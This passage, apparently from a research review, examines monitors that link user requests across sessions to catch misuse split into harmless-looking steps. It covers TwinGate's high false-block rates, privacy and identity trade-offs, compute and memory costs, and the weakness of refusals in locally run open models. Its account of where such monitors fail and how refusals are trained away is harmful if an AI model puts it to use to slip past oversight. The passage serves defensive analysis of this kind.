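Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in August 2026 that when a service can't tell which requests come from the same person, none of the practical defences they tested reliably prevented misuse without wrongly blocking too many requests. They included an adapted version of TwinGate, a defence from another paper with the same first author. The settings that met their limit on wrongly blocking harmless requests that resemble attack steps also blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary, unrelated requests. They did not retrain TwinGate for the new traffic, which may explain part of this failure, but a provider's own traffic would also differ from the training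 data.

### Retention, identity and privacy

Any method of linking requests has to store information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The per-user buffer stores relatively little, at most 30 requests for each person. But these are the requests that a classifier scored as most suspicious, and they may well include someone's questions about abuse, sex or drug use. A leak of the buffers could therefore do more damage than a leak of 30 random requests from each user.

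TwinGate doesn't require users' names, but its vectors are still sensitive because they preserve the meaning of what people asked. Its design also makes appeals difficult. It may block a user's request because it resembles a stranger's, and the provider can't fully explain that decision without revealing something about the stranger's request.

Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping vectors indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles. They merged similar vectors and removed those that had gone longest without a match. TwinGate performed almost as well with storage for only 25% of the traffic, but clearly worse with storage for 15%.

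How long to keep a record of someone's requests depends on the harm. Someone can finish a picture story in one sitting, so a record that expires after a day would cover most attempts. Manipulating a person can take weeks, so a monitor would need a much longer record of private conversations to follow it. The case for keeping that record is weaker, because manipulation is also where it is hardest to tell victims from manipulators.

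Identity checks make links between sessions more reliable. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could require stronger proof of identity or payment, much as banks do, to make accounts harder to replace. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

Identity checks also exclude people without identity documents or a bank card. Someone who shares a card with an abusive partner may have a good reason not to use it when asking for help. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one alternative, which could let people prove, for example, that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. A provider could also limit identity checks to particular features. They are easier to justify for editing photographs of real people than for every conversation with a chatbot.

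### Computing cost and delay

A monitor that rereads the whole history at every turn does much more work than a per-request check. Over a session of 20 prompts, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 prompts instead of 20, unless it can reuse earlier calculations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested early Anthropic filters that increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

TRACE needs no separate monitor, but the model has to write out its assessment before it replies. The assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 687 when the model refused an attack. At 50 tokens a second, a user in a harmless conversation would wait about five extra seconds for each reply to begin.

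Systems that run slow checks on only a few requests cause less delay. The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, and only the rest had to wait for a language model to compare conversations. TwinGate uses two small models that can run while the main model is still reading the prompt. On a server with four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second and checked 99% of them in under 0.3 seconds. That delay would hardly matter for pictures, which usually take several seconds to generate.

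Memory is a tighter limit. One of those processors can hold vectors for about 6 million requests, so at 1,700 requests a second it would fill in an hour. OpenAI's users generate 4 billion images a week. If each image took one request, storing a week of vectors would take about 670 processors, or about 170 if the provider kept a quarter of the vectors. Large companies can afford this, and specialised databases may lower the cost, but a small application builder probably could not run such a system alone.

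### Models on a user's own machine

All of these checks depend on a provider that receives the requests. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the only safeguard is the model's trained refusals, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that modest further training can remove them.

Provider-side checks work better against some harms than others. Hosted models are still somewhat more capable than open ones, so refusing to help with a difficult biology problem can deny a person help that a local model could not give. Sexual images and manipulative messages require much less capability. In tests by Lee and colleagues, some open image models produced prohibited pictures in response to more than half of single prompts.

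Checks on hosted services still matter for these harms because most people will not install and run their own model. For instance, the surge of sexualised Grok images followed the launch of a one-click feature on a large social network. When someone generates pictures locally, no service can check them unless they are uploaded to a website. A manipulative message written with a local model and sent privately may never be checked.
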